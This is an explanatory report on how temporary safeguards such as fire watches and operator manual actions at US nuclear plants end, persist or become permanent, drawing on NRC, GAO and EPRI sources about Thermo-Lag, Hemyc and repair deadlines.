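# Whether temporary procedural safeguards become permanent in high-hazard industries and AI deployment

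## What a temporary procedural safeguard is and how it can end

Cables and pipes in a nuclear power plant run between rooms through holes in fire-resistant walls, and a fire-rated seal fills the gap around them to keep a fire from spreading. When a technician finds a faulty seal, the plant normally keeps running, and someone walks past the spot every hour to look and smell for fire until the seal is replaced. One plant's operating specification, on file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires a patrol or a continuous watch near a faulty seal until it works again. The hourly patrol is the usual choice for a degraded fire barrier, according to the NRC's *Compensatory Measures to Satisfy the Fire Protection Program Requirements* (2005).

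That hourly walk is a temporary procedural safeguard ("temporary safeguard" for short), a measure that relies mainly on people following a procedure and stands in for a defective or missing technical protection until a permanent fix is in place. The permanent fix is the repair, redesign or software change that makes the walk unnecessary. Airlines, chemical companies, railways, owners of blocks of flats and companies that deploy AI systems all use temporary safeguards. They let an operator keep running with a known defect. The worry is that the fix never comes and the temporary safeguard becomes permanent.

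The NRC calls a temporary safeguard a compensatory measure. The idea entered US fire rules after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975, when a review group recommended that plants set up temporary measures wherever fire protection equipment was out of service. The NRC's 2015 reference work, *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, states that a compensatory measure is "not a permanent replacement for a regulatory requirement". *Operability Determinations* (2019), an NRC manual for inspectors, applies the term beyond fire protection and defines it as an interim action that lasts until the plant has finally corrected the problem. The action may support equipment that still works, monitor that equipment for signs of decline, or make failed equipment usable again.

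### Workarounds, permanent procedures and shutdowns

A workaround is a departure from the normal way of working that staff use to get past a defect, with or without formal approval. For example, an operator may have learned to hold a sticky switch down for a few extra seconds and told nobody. Unlike this workaround, a temporary safeguard in the strict sense has an assessment, an end date and a record that a repair is due, at least on paper.

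Industry usage is looser. EPRI, the US electricity industry's non-profit research institute, defines an operator workaround as an action that compensates for a defect until it is repaired, which is close to the definition of a temporary safeguard. EPRI adds that every workaround makes running the unit riskier. The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026) acknowledges that plants may also call their compensatory measures "Operator Work Arounds". Whether a measure counts as a temporary safeguard therefore depends less on its label than on whether somebody approved it and whether somebody is still obliged to fix the defect.

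A permanent procedure differs from a temporary safeguard because nobody is obliged to fix anything. A fire watch, a person trained to look out for fire, can be part of either. Having one stand beside a welder is a permanent procedure, because that is how welding is meant to be done. If the same person stands beside a broken seal, the watch is a temporary safeguard, because hardware should be doing that job.

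A complete shutdown removes the danger of operating a system, whereas a temporary safeguard only compensates for it while operation continues. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains that when a US reactor falls below one of the minimum equipment levels in its licence, the operator must shut it down or follow whatever remedial actions the licence allows. Switching off one function while the rest keeps running is an intermediate option.

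### Why engineers rank procedures below hardware

Safety engineers commonly sort protections into a hierarchy of controls. The version in the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, has five levels, with the most effective first:

1. Elimination, which removes the hazard altogether. In the fire example, no cables would pass through that wall.
2. Substitution, which swaps in something less dangerous, such as cable insulation that is harder to ignite.
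3. Engineering controls, which put a physical barrier or device between people and the hazard. The seal belongs here.
4. Administrative controls, which change how people work. The hourly patrol belongs here.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as breathing apparatus for whoever goes in.

The agency uses this order because the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a similar ranking for nuclear sites. The 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* puts passive measures first, then equipment that starts automatically, then equipment that a person has to start, and administrative measures last. ONR bases the order on expected reliability. Its existing guidance reserves administrative measures for cases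 where an engineered control is impossible or not reasonably practicable.

A sound seal works continuously without power, a signal or staff. The patrol works only if someone is on shift, goes to the right place, notices the smoke and reaches the control room in time. People also tire and make mistakes, and managers reassign them. When a plant wants to replace an automatic system with a person, the NRC tells inspectors to check whether that person can recognise the signal to act, whether there are enough staff, how long it takes to get to the equipment, and whether heat, radiation or poor visibility might stop them. The NRC does not allow this replacement for the automatic systems that keep a reactor within its safety limits, stating that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

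The NRC wrote a more everyday example for its inspectors. The ceiling of a records vault leaks, so staff put containers under it during rainstorms and log the problem for repair. A year later the leak is still there. Then heavy rain falls on a weekend, and the containers overflow because nobody is there to check them, which a repaired roof would not have required.

Procedures are still useful, and the ranking is a general expectation about reliability that can fail in a particular case. In a 1996 decision, the NRC defended fire watches by arguing that a person, unlike an automatic detector, can spot hazards before anything ignites and report what is burning and how big the fire is. ONR notes that having a strong measure high on the list is no reason to leave out weaker ones that add something. The CDC recommends administrative controls while an employer is still putting better ones in place,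 which is the purpose of a temporary safeguard. The case against procedures is about how long they are relied on, because a small chance of a missed patrol matters more over seven years than over two weeks.

According to the CDC, engineering controls can cost more upfront but tend to cost less to run over the long term. An operator looking only at this year's budget may therefore find it cheaper to continue patrols for another year than to install an engineering control. This is one of several pressures that theories of organisational drift try to explain.

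### The possible endings

Four words cover what can become of a temporary safeguard once its time is up.

| Outcome | Is the safeguard still in force? | Has the operator fixed the defect? | Does the operator still owe a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | No | Yes | No |
| Overdue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopted | Yes | No | No |
| Dropped | No | No | Possibly |

Replaced is the ending everyone intends: the new seal goes in and the walks stop.

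A temporary safeguard is overdue if it is still in force after the date or condition set for its end. Between 1992 and 1995, staff at one US plant found that the fireproof coating was too thin on more than a quarter of the steel beams in its safety-related buildings. They corrected most areas, and in 1997 they posted hourly patrols in the remaining three. According to the NRC, inspectors found those three areas still unrepaired in 2004. The plant blamed the delay on high radiation there and planned the work for 2005. The NRC expects such repairs at the first available opportunity, typically within 18 months, but it rated the delay as having very low safety significance, partly because the patrols were in place.

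A temporary safeguard can be overdue only if someone set an end date, and often nobody has. In a 1996 decision about a defective fire-barrier material, the NRC wrote that fire watches had no time limit, though it still expected plants to restore the barriers. A measure with no end date can run for a decade without officially being late. The NRC and EPRI later agreed, for tracking purposes, to classify a compensatory measure as long-term once it has been in place for more than 18 months. A long-term measure is not necessarily overdue, since a plant can justify a longer schedule.

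Adoption requires the operator to decide, usually with a regulator's consent or under its rules, to keep the procedure as the lasting arrangement. From then on, no fix is due. This can be proper. The NRC's 2005 guidance on defects has a heading, under final corrective action, for changing the "Facility or Procedures in Lieu of Full Restoration". If a careful analysis shows that the procedure protects people well enough, rebuilding the hardware may be a waste of money. But an adopted measure tends to go unnoticed. In separate guidance, the NRC asked its inspectors to look for workarounds that a plant had formalised as its long-term answer to a defect, because the plant might no longer track them as workarounds.

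Dropped means that the safeguard stops and the defect remains. The nearest thing to it in the NRC's collection of cases dates from 2002. A plant had rewritten its fire programme so that it could take sprinklers or fire barriers out of service without posting any watch, where the approved version had required one. The plant's reviewers argued that, with working smoke detectors in the area, a watch added very little. They gave no technical basis for this, and the inspectors recorded a violation. (Strictly, the plant dropped the requirement for watches in general, which would leave future defects uncovered too.)

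"Becoming permanent" can therefore mean either that a safeguard is overdue for replacement or that it has been adopted. The person patrolling the corridor at night would notice no difference. But if the safeguard is overdue, its replacement is still due, and a deadline, a budget or a regulator's order might still bring it about. Once a safeguard has been adopted, no replacement is due, so anyone who objects has to reopen the decision to keep it. Counting the two together would also classify some reasonable engineering judgments as failures.

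A safeguard has eroded when it is still in force on paper but people carry it out less strictly than its specification demands. This can happen at any stage, including in the first week. In 1995 inspectors found that a plant had rewritten its procedure to let a single "continuous" fire watch patrol several fire areas, passing through each at least once every 15 minutes. These patrols would still have been logged as a continuous watch, but the NRC concluded in 1998 that a continuous watch has to stay in its area the whole time. *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, appears to describe the same episode. It names the plant as Waterford, in Louisiana, and says the owner redefined the term "secretly". According to the NRC, the owner defended the change to the inspector, citing an NRC letter to another plant.

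### Why the true rate is hard to know

Each of these things happens, but how often is much harder to establish because the published cases are unrepresentative. The NRC's 2015 reference work, a typical example, reports that most inspections found the compensatory measure suited to the defect. It doesn't say how many inspections found this, and its detailed examples are mostly cases where something had gone wrong.

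Under the NRC procedure in force since July 2026, inspectors at a typical site with one reactor review at least 13 of the plant's assessments of questionable equipment each year, chosen by risk rather than at random. Only some of those involve a compensatory measure. Inspectors once had to include at least one operator workaround, but the NRC deleted that requirement in December 2016. Accident investigators see an even more selective set of cases, because they arrive only after a failure. A patrol that ran for nine days and stopped when the new seal arrived leaves a log sheet and a closed work order, but no published report.

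Even a complete count on a single day would overstate the share of temporary safeguards that last for years, because those are far more likely to be in force on the day of the count. Suppose a plant starts 100 temporary safeguards every year, of which 90 last one month and 10 last five years. After five years, an auditor would find, on average, 7.5 of the short ones in force (90 × 1/12) and 50 of the long ones (10 × 5). The long ones would make up 87% of the safeguards in force but only 10% of those the plant starts.

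The errors can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Adopted measures may drop off the list, and eroded ones appear to work until someone stands next to the seal and times the patrol. Simply lowering the rate found in the published cases would therefore be a mistake.

Calculating a true rate would require a register of every temporary safeguard an operator starts, including those that last a day, with a start date, a due date and an end date for each. The register would show what share ended on time and how far the rest overran. It would have to keep the original due date when managers grant an extension, or a measure extended six times could appear to have ended on time. It would also have to record the reason for each closure, since "closed" might mean replaced, adopted or dropped. The calculation should include measures still open when the data stop. A patrol still running after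 four years would count as "at least four years", much as medical researchers count patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Dates can't show whether a safeguard has eroded, so someone would also have to inspect the work.

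## How US nuclear plants are allowed to run with a known defect

Staff at every US reactor carry out thousands of tests and inspections a year, and some reveal defects while the reactor is running. Staff first judge whether the affected system can still do its safety job, and they may add a compensatory measure to make sure it can. They log the defect and schedule a repair, and the regulator's inspectors check a sample of these decisions.

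In a hypothetical plant, a motor-driven valve should open by itself whenever an emergency pump starts, to let cooling water reach the pump. Without the water, the pump would overheat after 30 minutes. During maintenance, a technician finds that the motor no longer responds to the start signal, though the valve still turns by hand.

### Judging whether the equipment still works

A reactor's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, list the equipment that has to work and limit how long the reactor may run without it. Suppose a valve breaks that isn't on the list, but a pump that is listed would soon fail without it. The NRC treats the support a pump needs as part of what makes it "operable", so the broken valve calls for an operability determination, a decision on whether there is reasonable assurance that the pump can perform its safety function. A licensed senior operator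 on shift makes the decision, even if engineers have written the analysis.

The senior operator must judge the pump either operable or inoperable. The NRC doesn't require certainty, and it accepts that a defect may have made failure more likely, so long as there is still a high degree of confidence that the pump will work. But the operator has to assume that the accident happens, and can't argue that the plant will probably never need the pump. Risk estimates may influence how quickly the plant makes the repair, but not whether the pump counts as operable.

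The decision to keep running a plant with a known defect can rest on analysis, a test, past experience or engineering judgement, so it can be wrong. *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* (Lochbaum, 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example of weak evidence. Staff test an impaired cooling system in January, when it is 18°F outside and the machinery in the room is off, and the room stays a degree or two below the limit. Lochbaum would not accept this result as grounds to keep operating, because it is little guide to a hot day with the machinery running. He also reports that inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found that the owner had reached the wrong conclusion about one reactor, and that the same problem affected the other two.

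The 2015 edition of the NRC's guidance, *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety*, split the decision into an immediate judgement and, where needed, a fuller one, often within 24 hours. The NRC dropped the two stages in 2019 and now expects an assessment "without undue delay".

In the example, nobody can be confident that the pump would keep running without automatic cooling, so the senior operator declares it inoperable. The plant then has a limited time to fix it. Safety systems usually have at least two independent sets of equipment, and the technical specifications typically let a reactor run on one set for a fixed period, often hours or days. If the limit here is 72 hours and the pump is still inoperable after that, the plant has to take the next step in its specifications, which may be to shut down. Some plants may calculate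 longer limits from risk estimates, and a plant may ask the NRC for temporary enforcement discretion if, for example, a forced shutdown would bring no safety benefit.

The technical specifications don't cover some equipment, including much of a plant's fire protection. If this equipment doesn't support anything they do cover, staff make a functionality assessment, a similar judgement about whether the equipment can do its job. No deadline in the technical specifications applies to this equipment. In 2015 the NRC noted that most plants had no specific process for these assessments and normally handled them through their repair-tracking system.

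### Giving the motor's job to a person

The plant can't get a new valve motor within 72 hours because the supplier needs five months. As a compensatory measure, it proposes that an operator walk to the valve and open it by hand within 20 minutes of the pump starting.

The NRC allows plants to use a compensatory measure to return inoperable equipment to operable status. If the senior operator accepts the plan, the pump counts as operable again and the 72-hour deadline no longer applies. The reactor can then run with the broken motor until it is repaired, and the repair date is a matter of judgement.

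The NRC's ban on replacing automatic safety-limit protection with a person doesn't apply to this valve, but the plant still has to show that a person can do the motor's job. The times and details on the right come from the invented example.

| What the plant has to show | How it might do so for the valve |
|---|---|
| Signal: the operator can tell when to act | A control-room light shows that the pump has started, and the crew know that somebody must now go to the valve |
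| Time: the job fits within the limit | In a trial, noticing the light and sending someone takes 2 minutes, the walk takes 6 and opening the valve takes 4, a total of 12 |
| Access: the operator can reach the valve and work there | The route and the room stay usable despite heat, radiation, chemicals, noise or poor visibility |
| Staffing: someone is available | Even the smallest permitted shift has a person free to go |
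| Training: staff know the job beforehand | The plant has written a procedure and trained every shift before relying on the measure |
| Design: nothing undoes or complicates the action | The valve won't close again when pressure changes, and the emergency procedures include the new step |

Finishing in twelve minutes under normal conditions isn't enough to show that an operator could do this in time during an accident. If putting on protective clothing took five more minutes and a detour around escaping steam took four, the total would be 21 minutes and the plan would fail. As an outside check, the NRC suggests finding out whether it has already approved the same manual action at a similar plant.

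Staff might prefer to leave the valve open all the time, because that would need no operator and the NRC generally wants compensatory measures to be simple and to have little effect on the crew. But this might divert water from other equipment. In 2015 the NRC gave the opposite example, in which closing a valve to stop a leak can change the flow to other components. If a measure temporarily changes the plant or its procedures, staff have to review its side effects under 10 CFR 50.59, the federal rule that determines whether the plant needs the NRC's approval first.

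### How soon the repair is due

Staff also log the broken motor in the plant's corrective action programme, the system they use to assign and track repairs. Deciding that the pump is operable today doesn't set a deadline for replacing the motor. Federal quality-assurance rules require plants to correct significant defects "promptly" but don't specify a number of days.

The NRC has tried to define that word since November 1991, when it sent reactor owners Generic Letter 91-18 (NRC, 1991) with two new sections of its inspection manual, one on resolving defects and one on operability. According to the NRC's *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020), the letter's standard was that the speed of a repair should be "commensurate with the safety significance of the issue". The NRC's *GL 91-18, Revision 1* (1997) describes what appears to be an earlier, stricter staff proposal, under which repairs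 could not wait beyond the next refuelling outage, the shutdown in which a plant replaces spent fuel.

In 2005 the NRC merged the two sections into one document, which later became Inspection Manual Chapter 0326. The December 2015 edition set no absolute time limit for repairs, but the NRC expected a plant to set a schedule and correct a defect "in a time frame commensurate with the safety significance of the condition". If the plant missed the "first available opportunity" without properly justifying a longer schedule, NRC staff would conclude that the repair was late and consider enforcement.

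In judging the delay, NRC staff could consider the time needed for design, approval and parts, and whether the work required a shutdown. Operators who wanted to restart a plant after a planned outage without making the repair had to explain why. This usually meant explaining a delay beyond the next refuelling outage. NRC staff would also look at whether site management had reviewed and approved the schedule.

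Suppose the plant can replace the valve motor only during a shutdown, and the next refuelling outage is 14 months away. Under the 2015 rule, waiting until then would probably have been acceptable. If the reactor had stopped for another reason in month eight, with the new motor already in the storeroom, the plant would have had to explain why it wasn't replacing the motor then. It would certainly have needed a justification to restart after the refuelling outage with the old motor still in place.

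The NRC rewrote the chapter in 2019, removing functionality assessments and "Anything CAP related" (CAP is the corrective action programme), according to its *Change Notice 19-032* (2019). The first-opportunity rule had been in the part on corrective action. In the current section on compensatory measures, the NRC tells inspectors to verify that the plant addresses the defect in line with its safety significance. The NRC also says there that a manual action should end promptly once the automatic one works again, but this doesn't help determine when the repair is due. The 2019 edition was still listed as current in the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for its inspection manual, issued on 28 August.

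In 2015 the NRC expected faster repairs when equipment was operable only because of a compensatory measure, and it wanted cases where a person replaced an automatic action resolved "expeditiously". The NRC repeats the instruction about those cases in the inspection procedure in force since July 2026. But a compensatory measure can also make a long wait easier to defend, because the remaining risk is lower if the person does the job well. The NRC accepted this kind of argument in the case of the thin fireproof coating.

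A single repair deadline for every defect would treat a slow leak and a failed emergency valve alike, and it might force a plant to shut down when the spare part was only a week away. But airlines use fixed repair intervals for many defects, and nuclear plants can work to fixed limits too, as they do under their technical specifications.

Lochbaum and Paul Gunter, of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, asked the NRC in 2017 to set a maximum duration for compensatory measures in fire protection. They argued that existing guidance was unenforceable and did not help inspectors decide how long was reasonable. The NRC refused in 2020. It agreed that guidance is not directly enforceable, but replied that plants' licences require them to carry out the compensatory measures in their fire programmes. This addresses the worry that a plant might skip its patrols, but is a weaker answer to the complaint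 about duration, because a plant can carry out every patrol and still postpone the repair. The NRC also wrote that Chapter 0326 "further clarified" its expectation of timely repairs, but the passage it quoted contains only the general standard of safety significance.

Under the 2015 guidance, a plant that didn't want to restore the original design could propose to accept the defect as it was or to make another change that compensated for it. In the example, it might ask to make the temporary safeguard, opening the valve by hand, permanent. The plant would then review the change under 10 CFR 50.59 and, if the rule required it, apply for a licence amendment. The NRC let the reactor keep running during this process if it stayed within its licence and technical specifications, but the corrective action remained open until the NRC approved the amendment or the plant resolved the defect in another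 way.

### Counting workarounds and judging their combined burden

A crew that can easily operate one valve by hand may still struggle with several such jobs at once. Suppose three defects each require ten minutes of the same operator's time, and all three jobs must be finished within 20 minutes of the start of an emergency. Each plan is acceptable on its own, but together they take 30 minutes, so the operator will miss at least one deadline.

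Under the NRC's *Operator Workarounds* (2002), inspectors checked twice a year whether a plant's workarounds, taken together, made a system less reliable or easier to misuse, affected several safety systems at once, or kept the crew from responding correctly and in time to an accident. The NRC budgeted 27 to 37 hours a year for these inspections at a site with one reactor.

Inspectors also looked for features that made an individual workaround prone to error. These included actions that went against operators' training, a component that now worked differently from similar ones, and reliance on spoken messages or on equipment designed for another purpose. The valve would raise at least one of these concerns if all the similar valves nearby still opened automatically, because an operator under pressure might assume that this one had opened too, or turn the wrong wheel.

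The NRC later dropped the dedicated review in stages. In 2006 it made the cumulative effect of workarounds one of the annual samples in its general inspection of how plants resolve problems. It later moved the workaround requirement to the operability inspections, where it lasted until December 2016. The NRC still tells inspectors reviewing a compensatory measure to check that it works as intended and that the plant has considered how other defects might affect the measure. These checks cover part of what the dedicated review examined, but only for the measures that inspectors select.

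EPRI's *Operator Workaround Guideline* (2018) recommends that every plant put one person in charge of workarounds, assess the risks of each one before starting it, and record and track those still in use. Its examples include draining a tank by hand because the automatic drain has failed, and switching a pump on and off by hand because its controls have failed. Such jobs add to what EPRI calls operator burden, and can leave staff less able to supervise the plant or respond to an emergency. EPRI warns that without a process for managing workarounds, abnormal conditions can last long enough to "become the new normal".

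The guideline draws on a literature search and plants' descriptions of their practices, and the plants that EPRI thanks appear to be mainly coal- and gas-fired rather than nuclear. It gives useful advice on keeping a register, but it doesn't establish how long nuclear workarounds last. The number of workarounds also depends on the definition. EPRI puts disabled alarms, temporary pumps and electrical jumpers (wires that bypass part of a circuit) in a separate category, temporary alterations, partly because they often don't need an operator to perform them. A plant with a short list of workarounds may therefore have many other temporary arrangements. The total is also a poor measure of burden, because draining a tank once a shift counts the same as having to reach a valve within 20 minutes of an accident.

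### What inspectors ask about old problems

The NRC now reviews delayed repairs mainly under its inspection procedure *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), which took effect in its latest version on 1 September. One of the procedure's ten objectives is to review how the plant tracks trends in "long-standing, unresolved problems". The NRC strengthened its reviews of such problems in 2003 in response to damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

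Twice a year, inspectors review a plant's records for trends that might point to a more serious safety issue. The records should include repair backlogs and lists of workarounds and other things that make operators' work harder. The NRC suggests they look for signs that a plant has come to accept a defect. For example, staff may repeatedly decide to use a part "as is", loosen the standard it has to meet, accept a smaller safety margin, or issue the same work order again and again.

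When a plant defers or cancels a repair, the NRC expects it to evaluate the decision and consider what will protect the plant in the meantime. Its example of poor performance is a plant that repeatedly fails to evaluate deferrals, when this leaves unnecessary or uncompensated risk. Postponing the valve repair once probably wouldn't fit that description.

Inspectors have limited time. The two trend reviews take 20 to 24 hours per site, and inspectors examine another seven to nine selected issues in depth each year. A separate team inspection looks at the plant's whole system for resolving problems, and for some issues it goes back at least five years. In May 2026 the NRC narrowed the scope of this inspection and changed it from every two years to every three. In September it adjusted the inspection's hours to fit a one-week visit, generally by two people. Inspectors based at the plant also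 read its corrective action records daily, as the NRC pointed out in 2020, so they may well notice the broken valve motor. But if the plant replaces the motor after 14 months, the motor could break and be replaced between two team inspections, and the team would see only the closed record.

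## Fire watches and manual actions at US nuclear plants

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks when the flame set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and left the operators unable to monitor the reactor normally. This account comes from *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

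Until then, a US nuclear plant's fire protection generally passed if it met industry standards and satisfied a major fire insurer, so it resembled the protection at a coal-fired power station. In November 1980 the NRC published Appendix R, a set of detailed rules for reactors that were running before 1979. Newer reactors have similar conditions in their licences. The aim is that a single fire can't disable both a set of shutdown equipment and its backup. Where the cables for both run through the same area, the plant has to protect one set in one of three ways:

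- a gap of more than 20 feet (6 metres) with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment
- a barrier that withstands fire for three hours
- a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment.

A plant that can't do any of these needs a separate means of shutting the reactor down.

About half of the country's nuclear plants were already built or nearly finished when the rules arrived, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Fire Protection*. Moving cables 20 feet apart in a finished building is hard, so many plants wrapped them in fire-resistant material instead or asked the NRC for an exemption. A plant could get an exemption by showing that its existing arrangement was as safe as the one in the rules. By 2001 the NRC had granted over 900 exemptions.

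### The wraps that failed

Thermo-Lag, a widely used fire wrap, passed its manufacturer's tests but failed new tests of its one-hour and three-hour fire ratings in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's Inspector General found that the NRC and the plants had accepted falsified results.

An NRC team that began work in June 1991 judged the danger to be low, because plants had other fire defences and a degraded wrap would still give some protection. The NRC therefore accepted fire watches until the plants had corrected the problem. This was a big job because each affected plant had to survey its wrapped cables, design test versions, decide what counted as a pass and redesign whatever failed.

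The NRC took more than ten years to deal with Hemyc, another common wrap. In small-scale tests in 1993, about a third of the assemblies of various wraps performed unacceptably. The NRC called the Hemyc results inconclusive, although the Inspector General later reported that Hemyc had failed. Inspectors raised more concerns in 1999 and 2000, and the NRC started a larger test programme in 2001. In 2005 a laboratory ran sixteen tests on typical installations and found that Hemyc did not last an hour. In 2006 the NRC told plants that using Hemyc might breach their licences.

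The NRC says it delayed because it needed time to research open questions about Hemyc, and that other defences kept plants safe in the meantime. But in January 2008 the Inspector General reported that several wraps that had failed tests were still installed around the country, and that the NRC had no current record of where they were.

### What watches and manual actions can do

Plants used two human substitutes for the wraps: fire watches and operator manual actions.

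A continuous fire watch stays inside one fire area, a part of the plant enclosed by fire barriers. If the area has several rooms, one person may cover them all by looking into each every 15 minutes, with five minutes' leeway, provided nobody is welding or grinding there. An hourly watch makes 24 patrols in 24 hours. Each patrol has 15 minutes' leeway, but the plant can't keep using the leeway to make fewer patrols. The NRC generally accepts an hourly watch in areas with working automatic detectors, and one person can often cover several areas on a round. Areas without working detectors normally need a continuous watch.

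A fire watch looks for hazards and must know where the nearest phone is and how to report to the control room. Some plants also train fire watches to use extinguishers.

An hourly watch is bad at catching a fast fire. The NRC's 2015 reference work gives a hypothetical example in which a three-hour fire wrap directly above electrical cabinets has cracks wide enough to show the cables inside. A cabinet fire would damage the cables in five to eight minutes, while the plant's fire brigade takes ten minutes on average to arrive. The plant's fire programme calls for an hourly watch, which the NRC says would clearly be inadequate on its own. If the fire is equally likely to start at any point between patrols, the chance that the next patrol arrives before the cables are damaged is only about 8% to 13%. A sound wrap would have protected the cables for three hours even if nobody had noticed the fire.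 In an area like this, the patrol is mainly useful for removing hazards before a fire starts.

In an operator manual action, a person goes to a piece of equipment and operates it by hand because fire has damaged the cables and the control room can no longer do so. They might open a valve so that a pump can run, or stop a pump that is malfunctioning because of the fire. The NRC acknowledges that manual actions can be a better safeguard than an hourly patrol when circuits burn. However, they depend on people acting correctly and quickly after a fire has started. Staff at one site told GAO that they relied on more than 20 manual actions that had to be done within 25 minutes.

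Fire watches and manual actions can complement each other. In 1996 NRC inspectors found a plant that was using only hourly fire watches to compensate for several flaws in its shutdown design. The plant hadn't told its operators about the flaws or given them an interim plan for shutting down. After a fire in one of the affected areas, they would have had to work out what had failed and make a significant number of repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

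### What the auditors found

GAO auditors visited 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites between September 2007 and June 2008, covering 20 of the 104 reactors then operating. They interviewed managers and the NRC inspectors based there, looked at records and equipment, and watched part of one fire inspection. They chose the sites to cover different regions, reactor types, ages and safety records, including some reactors with serious inspection findings. The sample is therefore not representative, and GAO warned against generalising from it.

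At one reactor, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. This is a worse sign than a long watch over Thermo-Lag, because the plant wasn't waiting for national tests to show whether the material worked. Officials at several reactors said they typically used fire watches whenever a fire protection feature was deficient. NRC regional officials confirmed that most compensatory measures were fire watches, and that many dated from the failures of Thermo-Lag and Hemyc.

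The numbers for manual actions were larger. One site relied on 584 that the NRC had approved under 15 exemptions. Another site, with two reactors, had more than 1,200 that its officials hoped to eliminate. The NRC had approved some manual actions as lasting arrangements in the 1980s, so these figures are not counts of temporary safeguards that became permanent. The total of 900 exemptions also does not show how many manual actions there were, because some exemptions covered other things and a single exemption could cover dozens of actions.

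The NRC couldn't supply a national figure. It didn't require plants to report their manual actions, and it had no central list of compensatory measures. It had stopped tracking exemptions after 2001, and some of the older records were on microfiche. The inspectors at each plant said they always knew which measures were in place, but headquarters officials rarely reviewed this information. One NRC commissioner told GAO that the agency needed a central database, though he added that not having one didn't necessarily mean safety had suffered.

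In a June 2008 audit, GAO recommended that the NRC create a database and define how long a compensatory measure could last. The next month, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to plan a baseline for measuring progress. They suggested counting every fire protection deficiency that plants were compensating for in 2007 and recording how the plants did so. The NRC later put a guide to its exemption records online, and from 2009 it worked with EPRI to collect data on compensatory measures that had lasted more than 18 months.

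According to GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012), the NRC reported that the number of plant areas with long-term compensatory measures rose between June and December 2011. GAO did not give the numbers. The data left out the 47 reactors that were moving to a different fire standard, and it counted areas rather than measures, which can differ because one patrol can cover several areas.

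NRC officials thought the rise came from work on short circuits caused by fire, but they hadn't done an analysis to check. The dates fit their explanation. The NRC issued new guidance on short circuits in November 2009, and a measure that passed the 18-month mark in the second half of 2011 must have started soon after that, between about December 2009 and June 2010. If they were right, the increase may reflect plants finding old problems rather than neglecting new ones. In April 2012 the officials expected the number to fall after a deadline that November, but by August they were no longer sure.

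For the 2012 report, GAO questioned operators at 12 plants with 24 reactors. Six plants were staying under the older rules and six were moving to the new standard. This sample wasn't representative either. Five of the six plants staying under the older rules had compensatory measures in place while they worked on the short-circuit problem.

### Approving or removing the manual actions

The legal status of manual actions had long been unclear. Appendix R doesn't list them as a way to protect shutdown equipment, so a plant with a pre-1979 reactor needs an exemption to use them. A plant with a newer reactor can use them if the reactor's licence allows it and the plant can show that they won't interfere with a safe shutdown. Some plants had used manual actions since the rules took effect in 1981, but NRC and plant officials told GAO that most of the reactors using them had started in the mid-1990s,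 after Thermo-Lag failed.

When the NRC began regular fire inspections in 2000, its inspectors found manual actions without written approval. Some plant operators said NRC officials had approved the actions verbally. Others had copied actions the NRC had accepted in similar situations. NRC officials said inspectors might not have objected because they believed the actions were safe.

In March 2005 the NRC proposed changing Appendix R to allow any feasible and reliable manual action, as long as the area had fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. The change would have formally adopted many manual actions at once. The industry objected to the cost of the sprinklers. Officials at one reactor estimated that this requirement and other proposed rules could cost up to $12 million at that reactor, and said that plants would still have to request many exemptions. The NRC withdrew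 the proposal in March 2006, partly because of these objections.

Three months later it gave plants until March 2009 either to apply for exemptions or to change their hardware so that they no longer needed the manual actions. Staff at most of the reactors that GAO visited planned to seek exemptions or move to the new fire standard, because changing the hardware would take too many resources. At these plants, the deadline did more to bring the manual actions into formal compliance than to replace them with equipment.

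The short-circuit problem took longer to resolve. Fire can damage cables in a way that makes a pump start or a valve close without a command. Plants had planned for one such malfunction at a time, but industry tests in 2001 showed that several could happen together or in quick succession. The NRC had already suspended formal enforcement on this issue in March 1998 to give the industry time to develop an acceptable approach. In 2009 it gave plants until 2 November 2012 to finish their repairs or apply for an exemption or licence amendment, and required adequate compensatory measures in the meantime. The leniency lasted more than 14 years.

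In 2010, industry representatives proposed counting the tours operators already made once per shift, every 8 or 12 hours, as the compensatory measure. The NRC refused to accept the tours alone because it regarded the defect as equivalent to a missing fire barrier. It accepted them at the Millstone plant, where staff also checked the fire detectors more closely.

In a January 2012 industry survey covering plants with 46 of the 57 reactors under the older rules, seven operators said they wouldn't be ready by that year's deadline. Of the six such plants GAO contacted, one had to wait for its next maintenance shutdown, and the operator of another thought it might need until 2014.

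### The move to NFPA 805

Since 2004, plants have been able to follow NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard, instead of the older fire rules. Under this standard, a plant estimates where fires could start, how likely they are, how they would spread and whether the reactor could still shut down safely. It then concentrates on the areas with the most risk, rather than applying the same separation distances and barrier ratings everywhere. If a missing barrier adds little risk, the plant may not have to install one, and the fire watch can end. By 2012, the operators of 47 reactors had switched to NFPA 805 or planned to.

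GAO visited two plants that took different approaches. One was building a separate facility from which staff could shut down the reactors if fire disabled the main circuits. Its operators expected the construction and the new risk analysis to end their long-term compensatory measures, mostly fire watches. The other plant still had large amounts of degraded wrap. It had added detectors that sense particles from overheating cables before smoke appears, and its analysis showed that the wrap and the extra equipment together gave enough protection.

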